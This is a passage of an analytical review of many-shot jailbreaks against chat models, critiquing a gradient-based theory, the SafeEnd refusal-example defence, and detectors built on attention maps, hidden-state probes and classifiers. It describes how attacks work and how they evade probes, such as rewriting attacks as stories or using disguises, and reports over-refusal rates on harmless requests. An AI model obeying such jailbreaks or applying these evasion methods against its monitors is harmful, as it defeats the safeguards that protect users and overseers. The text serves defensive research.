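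Dherin and colleagues extended the result to many layers and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear rules to number pairs (linear regression). The two computations agreed to about one part in a million. The weights never change, however, and the model never computes $M$. The identity also holds for any context, including a recipe or a series of refusals, so it doesn't explain why harmful demonstrations in particular lead to harmful answers.

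To resemble training, the updates must also improve the model's performance on the examples. Adding the context one token at a time gives a series of weight matrices. Dherin and colleagues write each change in the series as a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights to reduce an error. They point out that one can write any series of additive changes this way by choosing a suitable error for each step. The comparison with training therefore depends on whether that error measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrated answers.

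They show that, for attention without softmax, suitable weights make the context equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. For ordinary softmax attention, their evidence is experimental. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates and real fine-tuning reduced the test error by similar amounts and changed the weights in similar directions. They did not test a chat model or any language task.

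### From an identity to harmful fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies this idea to jailbreaks. It starts with an attacker who can fine-tune the model on $N$ harmful answers, adding up one gradient for each. It then describes the effect of reading the same answers in a prompt as a shift in the hidden state $Z$ of the target request $x$:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

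Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error on the $i$th harmful answer, $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Each term describes how the request's hidden state would move if training made the $i$th answer slightly more likely. The paper concludes that a model reading a many-shot prompt is in effect the fine-tuned model.

The argument assumes much of its conclusion, because the derivation defines the shifted hidden state as the one that a gradient step on the harmful answers would produce, and then expands that definition. The update in Dherin and colleagues' work is exact, but nobody has shown that in a chat model with softmax attention it is a gradient step on the demonstrated answers.

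The formula also doesn't predict that the drift grows with the number of demonstrations, because it divides the sum by $N$. If every demonstration contributes the same vector $g$, the total shift is $-\eta g$ whether there is 1 demonstration or 16. When the contributions vary, adding demonstrations makes the average steadier without lengthening it. The drift would grow only if $\eta$ grew with $N$, and the paper gives no reason for that. Without the division, the shift after 16 demonstrations would be 16 times as large as after 1, which fits the paper's claim of near-linear drift but not the diminishing returns in behaviour. Either way, the approximation is meant for small shifts, and the drift in the paper's plot is large.

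### The safety example as a test

The paper tests its theory with a defence called SafeEnd. The defender adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the target request and before the model answers. According to the paper, this example causes an opposing update that moves the request's hidden state back towards refusal:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

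The causal mask rules this out for the request's own tokens. The safety example comes after them, so the second term is exactly zero for those tokens. The example can affect only its own tokens and later positions, including the one where the answer begins. If the defence works, the model's state changes at those positions, while the request's hidden states remain as the attack left them.

The defence worked in the paper's tests, but its effect depended heavily on the example's position. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public test sets. The last column is for Crescendo, the attack that escalates over several turns.

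| Place of the safety example | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety example | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| After the target request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The paper argues that one refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because refusals produce an unusually large, concentrated gradient. The gradient's size can't be the main reason, because a refusal's effect depends on its position, which the paper's formula leaves out. The same refusal placed at the start of the prompt lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench by only 5.5 points. Another defence in the comparison inserted ten safety examples, but it did far less than one refusal in the right place and left the success rate at 55.0%.

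Recency explains most of this pattern. In earlier experiments, harmful demonstrations also had the most effect near the end of the prompt, and refusals placed before a long attack had little effect. The paper attributes the success of the final position to its closeness to the answer, immediately before it. However, that position is also the only one of the three that comes after the target request. Placing the example just before the request would show how much the order of the two matters. Placing a harmless question and answer after the request would show whether any interruption stops the attack from working.

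With the safety example added, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.2% of harmless requests in one test of over-caution, up from 9.0%, and 8.4% in another, up from 8.0%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. The recency effect therefore can't come from copying the last answer, since that would make the model refuse harmless requests too. The example seems to strengthen the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests specifically. These tests apparently included no many-shot attack, so the results could differ after a long run of harmful demonstrations.

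The baseline figures are less certain than the table suggests, because the paper gives conflicting results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without a defence. For Qwen, it reports both 22.0% and 39.5% at 32 demonstrations. For Llama, the main results give a success rate of 63.5% at 32 demonstrations, but the text on longer attacks gives 63.5% as the peak, reached at 64. The comparison of positions used 32 demonstrations, so if Llama's true rate there is lower than 63.5%, the small benefit of placing the example at the start could disappear. The fall to 4.2% is far too large to result from this discrepancy.

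The defence looks promising in practice. It reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench to between 3.5% and 4.5% on all four models in the main comparison, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at only about 10%. It added about 0.05 seconds per answer on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the defence may work for a different reason from the one that inspired it, and these results are stronger evidence about the role of position than about the role of gradients.

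### Where the accounts make different predictions

In their simplest forms, both accounts predict that the order of the examples makes no difference, because evidence and gradients each add up to the same total in any order. The order effects contradict this prediction, but both accounts can be revised to explain them. In the evidence account, the model might allow for the assistant's character changing during a conversation, and so give recent behaviour more weight. In the gradient account, training on one example after another can favour the latest ones. Other experiments would be needed to choose between the accounts.

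To compare prompting with real training, researchers could take a small training step on 16 harmful demonstrations and record how the model's hidden state for a fixed request shifts. They could then put the same demonstrations in the original model's prompt and record the shift again. The training account predicts that the two shifts point in similar directions, and that a training step on harmless answers matches the shift from the harmful prompt less closely. The belief account doesn't require any similarity.

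**Transfer to new questions.** Training makes the same weight change for every input, whereas Dherin and colleagues' update is different for every token. They combined these updates into one fixed change, fitted on a sample of inputs. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression, the fixed change worked nearly as well on new inputs once the sample was large enough. Repeating this test with the yes-or-no personality questions would show whether a fixed change can replace demonstrations in a chat model. If it worked only on the questions used to fit it, "training" would be a misleading name for what the demonstrations do.

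**Undoing an attack.** In the belief formula, evidence keeps accumulating after the model has tipped toward complying. With the invented values above, it reaches 12 after 64 demonstrations and 24 after 256, so cancelling it takes twice as much opposing evidence. In ordinary training, gradients shrink as a model gets better at predicting the answers, so later demonstrations should add little that needs undoing. SafeEnd held the attack's success rate on Llama to about 4% or less from 32 to 256 demonstrations, which looks more like the ordinary training pattern. But its safety example was in the strongest position and success was already near zero, so a difference could easily be hidden. A better test would place refusals just before the target request and count how many are needed to make the model refuse again after 64 demonstrations and after 256.

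If the model is forming a belief about the assistant, harmful answers from another speaker should have little effect. The training account doesn't clearly predict this, because its formula includes only questions and answers. The existing evidence is mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery's attacks mostly failed when invented labels replaced the real speaker markers. Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced the markers, which changed the intercept of the power law but hardly changed its slope. The hidden states of their substitute markers came to resemble those of the real ones as demonstrations accumulated. Under the belief account, the model may first have had to learn which speaker was the assistant. If so, attacks with unfamiliar markers should begin to work only after the markers' hidden states have changed.

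**Steering towards refusal.** The belief formula makes an exact prediction about steering, which researchers could test on harmful requests instead of personality questions. Equal increases in steering should produce equal increases in $(N^*)^{1-\alpha}$. In the example, where $\alpha$ is 0.5, this quantity is the square root of the tipping point. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 3 raises the tipping point from 16 to 36. Doubling that steering should raise it to 64, since the square roots are 4, 6 and 8. The training account gives no reason to expect this spacing, and the spacing would not hold if demonstrations changed the direction along which the model represents compliance.

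## Detecting an attack from attention maps and hidden states

A developer might be able to detect an attack by turning measurements of attention and hidden states into a score and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Length alone would separate many-shot jailbreaks from short everyday questions. It is harder to separate them from ordinary long prompts, such as 200 labelled customer complaints followed by a new one, or a transcript of abusive messages that a moderator wants summarised.

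### Attention to the system prompt

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, measure how a small model attends to its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. They reason that a jailbreak tries to override those instructions, so it should change how the model attends to them. The detector has four steps:

1. It places a fixed system prompt, such as an instruction to avoid harmful content, before the user's prompt.
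2. It runs Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, until the model produces one token.
3. It records the attention weights from that token to each token of the system prompt, for every head in the last layer. A system prompt of 20 tokens and a layer of 32 heads give 640 numbers.
4. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labels the prompt from those numbers.

Siska and Sankaran trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless chatbot prompts that GPT-4 had written. They tested it on 269 jailbreaks collected from forums and social media, 577 new variants generated by language models, and 2,000 harmless questions from a set of real search queries. Inputs could be up to about 8,500 tokens long.

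The detector had an F1 score of 0.86 on both sets of jailbreaks, with the threshold set so that more than 99% of alarms in the test were real. It caught about 76% of attacks at that setting. A classifier that used only text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, did almost as well on the collected jailbreaks (0.85) but worse on the new variants (0.67). Attention therefore seems to add information when the wording of attacks changes.

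However, the harmless test questions were much shorter than typical jailbreaks. A long user prompt competes with the system prompt for attention, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise length. Siska and Sankaran standardise the weights within each head. If they standardise each prompt separately, an equal fall in attention across the whole system prompt would cancel out, but length could still change the pattern of weights. Testing the classifier on long harmless prompts would settle the question, but they did not do this.

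The method also depends heavily on the small model and the system prompt. With Phi-3.5-mini, a newer model with safety training, F1 fell to 0.62 and the method caught about 45% of attacks. Any change to the system prompt requires new training data. Siska and Sankaran appear to have chosen the best wording by its score on the new variants, which would inflate that score.

### Averaged attention maps

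Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compare whole attention maps. For each layer, they average the maps over all heads and all prompts of one kind, then subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta A = \bar A_{\text{jailbreak}} - \bar A_{\text{harmless}}$$

In three instruction-trained models, the differences appeared in small regions of the map, which Kadali and Papalexakis interpret as targeted rerouting of attention. They report no detection score for these maps. Even if attention weights reliably measured influence, a difference between two averages would not show how to classify a single prompt. The averages also combine prompts of different lengths, padded to a common size. If the jailbreaks were longer on average, the maps would differ wherever the shorter prompts contained only padding.

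Their classifier uses the vectors that attention writes and the hidden states. For each layer, they stack these into a three-dimensional block of numbers and approximate it with 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{n,t,k} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r(n)\,b_r(t)\,c_r(k)$$

Here $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token position and $k$ the entry in the vector. The 20 values $a_r(n)$ measure how strongly prompt $n$ shows each pattern, and a small classifier uses them to label the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis trained the classifier on a public set of labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Its F1 score was high in all eight models they tested, even in early layers.

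Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that models encode adversarial intent soon after receiving the input. A simpler explanation is that the models are responding to vocabulary, since most of the jailbreaks used role-play or told the model to ignore its rules, and an early layer could easily pick up the distinctive wording of such prompts. The paper does not report the lengths of the prompts or the score of a classifier that uses only their words.

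They also used the classifier to decide which layers to skip while a model was answering. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. They counted incoherent output as a stopped attack. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar attacks.

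Hu and colleagues found that attention to the harmful request falls in several types of attack, but they used this to design a defence rather than a detector. A detector based on their attention rate would require identifying the request's tokens and measuring the attention they receive when the request appears alone. Ordinary long prompts would also lower the rate.

### Yin and colleagues' head-output detector

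Yin and colleagues built a detector on the finding that some heads keep responding to harm during a successful attack. It needs only one pass through the prompt:

1. It measures how far each head's output at the end of the instruction lies along the refusal direction.
2. It standardises the result against harmless prompts, as in the head analysis, giving a score $z$.
3. It keeps the heads whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3.
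4. It averages the $m$ highest scores and raises an alarm if the result $Z$ exceeds a threshold:

$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{top } m} z$$

Suppose five heads score 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2. Their average is 1, but the average of the top three is 2.67. Averaging only the highest scores keeps heads that an attack has suppressed from cancelling out the others.

Yin and colleagues call the detector training-free because they don't train any model weights, but they used labelled prompts to find the refusal direction, select the heads, and set $m$ and the threshold. They also suggest that a small subset of components is enough, but in Llama-3-8B the detector averages 875 of the 1,055 candidates. That model has only 1,024 heads, so the candidates must include other signals, which they don't identify in their description of the method.

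They tested the detector on ten public datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They calculated macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) for each dataset and weighted the results by dataset size. Llama-3-8B scored 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically to label harmful text. Llama-2-7B scored only 0.752.

Llama-3-8B's small overall lead over WildGuard comes mainly from ToxicChat, a set of toxic messages from real conversations that has about a fifth of the total weight. Llama-3-8B scored 0.804 on it, against 0.707 for WildGuard. WildGuard scored higher on all three adversarial datasets (0.978 against 0.943, 0.970 against 0.964, and 0.922 against 0.891), so the overall lead doesn't come from better detection of jailbreaks. With Llama-2-7B, simply checking for a refusal worked better than the detector on one adversarial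 dataset (0.832 against 0.797).

Yin and colleagues included many-shot prompts in their analysis of heads, but they don't describe any of the ten detector datasets as many-shot. They also didn't compare attacks with ordinary prompts of the same length. Their harmless baseline came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly short instructions, so a long run of harmless examples could shift the heads' scores enough to cause false alarms.

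Even short harmless prompts caused many false alarms when they resembled harmful ones. The Llama-3-8B detector correctly passed only 41.8% of a set of difficult harmless requests, although the model's own refusal behaviour passed even fewer, at 32.9%.

### Probes on prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The short attacks contained fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code. They made ordinary long prompts from real coding requests in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

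A probe gives every token a score, and the rule for combining those scores largely determined how well it worked on long prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
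| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over all the tokens in a long prompt can hide a short harmful request almost completely. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and an alarm goes off if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, which sets off the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, almost the same as it would be without the request.

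Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to set off an alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets one off 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of isolated errors.

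Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore prefer to change how the probe combines scores. Their research informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Unlike these attacks, a many-shot jailbreak has harmful text throughout the prompt, so a plain average might detect it more easily than a single request surrounded by code. A probe that reads only the last token could have more trouble detecting it, since hidden states there drift towards the harmless side as demonstrations accumulate. Probes that read every token could still respond to the demonstrations, but they might respond just as strongly when a user quotes the same text for a legitimate reason.

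### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

The Gemini probes examine only the user's input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also monitors the answer as Claude writes it. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that combines hidden states from all layers, scores each token and keeps a running average. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines that model's score with the probe's.

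The researchers trained the probe on artificially generated exchanges and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. With the probe alone, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, close to the rate for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes much more compute to run.

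Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens for this test. At 300 tokens per demonstration, an exchange would fit about 65 demonstrations, so the test does not cover the longest many-shot prompts. They don't give a separate result for many-shot attacks of any length.

They also ran the complete system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious weakness. None found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

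Reading the answer should help distinguish attacks from ordinary long prompts that contain harmful examples. The two kinds of prompt may produce similar hidden states, but a moderator who supplies 100 abusive messages and asks for labels gets a list of labels, while an attacker who supplies 100 harmful exchanges gets harmful instructions if the attack works. However, the system can't recognise the difference until the model has started to answer.

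### How many alarms are real

A detector with impressive test scores can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 19,998 false alarms:

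$$\frac{95}{95 + 19{,}998} \approx 0.0047$$

In ordinary use, only about 0.5% of the detector's alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, about 98% would be. For half of its alarms to be real in ordinary use, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

The next table applies the same assumed attack rate to published results to allow a rough comparison. Real rates may differ. The Gemini figures come from the long prompts.

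| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 76% | about 0.2% | about 4% |
| Gemini probe, highest ten-token average | 97.0% | 1.23% | 0.8% |
| Gemini probe, highest-scoring token | 100% | 44.0% | 0.02% |

The estimate for AttentionDefense is particularly uncertain because 99% precision on the new variants means only about 4 false alarms among 2,000 harmless questions, and one or two more would change the result considerably. Those questions were also short, so the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts could be much higher.

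False alarms matter less if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, attacks could make up at most about 0.2% of the traffic that Anthropic's probe sends to a second stage, and up to 20% of what is still flagged after that stage. The second check helps most when its mistakes differ from the first detector's. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with an external classifier's. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate, though with wide margins of error, by combining methods and sending about 8% of prompts to a language model for a second check.

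### Mistaking other prompts for attacks

Harmless prompts with many examples have the same repeated layout as a many-shot jailbreak, so a detector that learns to recognise a long series of questions and answers would flag them all. Adding such prompts to the harmless training data should help if they match the attacks as closely as a good control context does.

Quoted harmful text can cause false alarms. Moderators, security teams and safety researchers have reasons to give a model long collections of harmful material. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where legitimate questions can look much like requests for help with an attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of short questions of this kind and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, but only 0.7% of unrelated short prompts. A false alarm rate measured on everyday traffic can therefore greatly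 underestimate the rate for people who work with sensitive material.

A detector can also score well by learning the prompt's length or template, much as Sorokoletova and colleagues' probes mainly picked up whether a request was a poem. A simple classifier trained only on the number of tokens and speaker markers can check for this. If it does nearly as well as the detector on the same prompts, the internal signals have added little. The earlier comparison of harmful and harmless target requests after the same demonstrations would also show whether a detector responds to the request at all.

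Attackers can evade detection by changing their methods. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks as stories and kept those that still led to harmful answers. Their selected probe missed 42.5% of these, compared with 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreak methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary text classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

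However, evading a detector can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two disguises that had worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Who can use these methods

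A company that runs its own model can read hidden states with very little extra computation, because the model already produces them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Reading complete attention maps is less practical for long prompts, because the maps grow with the square of the prompt's length.

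Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its internals. Customers who use a closed model through an API generally can't, so they depend on the provider's detector. Or they could run a smaller open model alongside the closed one and look for attacks in the smaller model's internals, as AttentionDefense does. But the smaller model might react differently from the closed one, and its context window would have to fit the whole prompt.

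Outside researchers can repeat the experiments of Yin and colleagues on the same open models, but they can't check the probes in Gemini or Claude unless Google or Anthropic gives them access to the models' internals. Open models are harder to protect, though, because people who run them on their own computers can leave the detector out.
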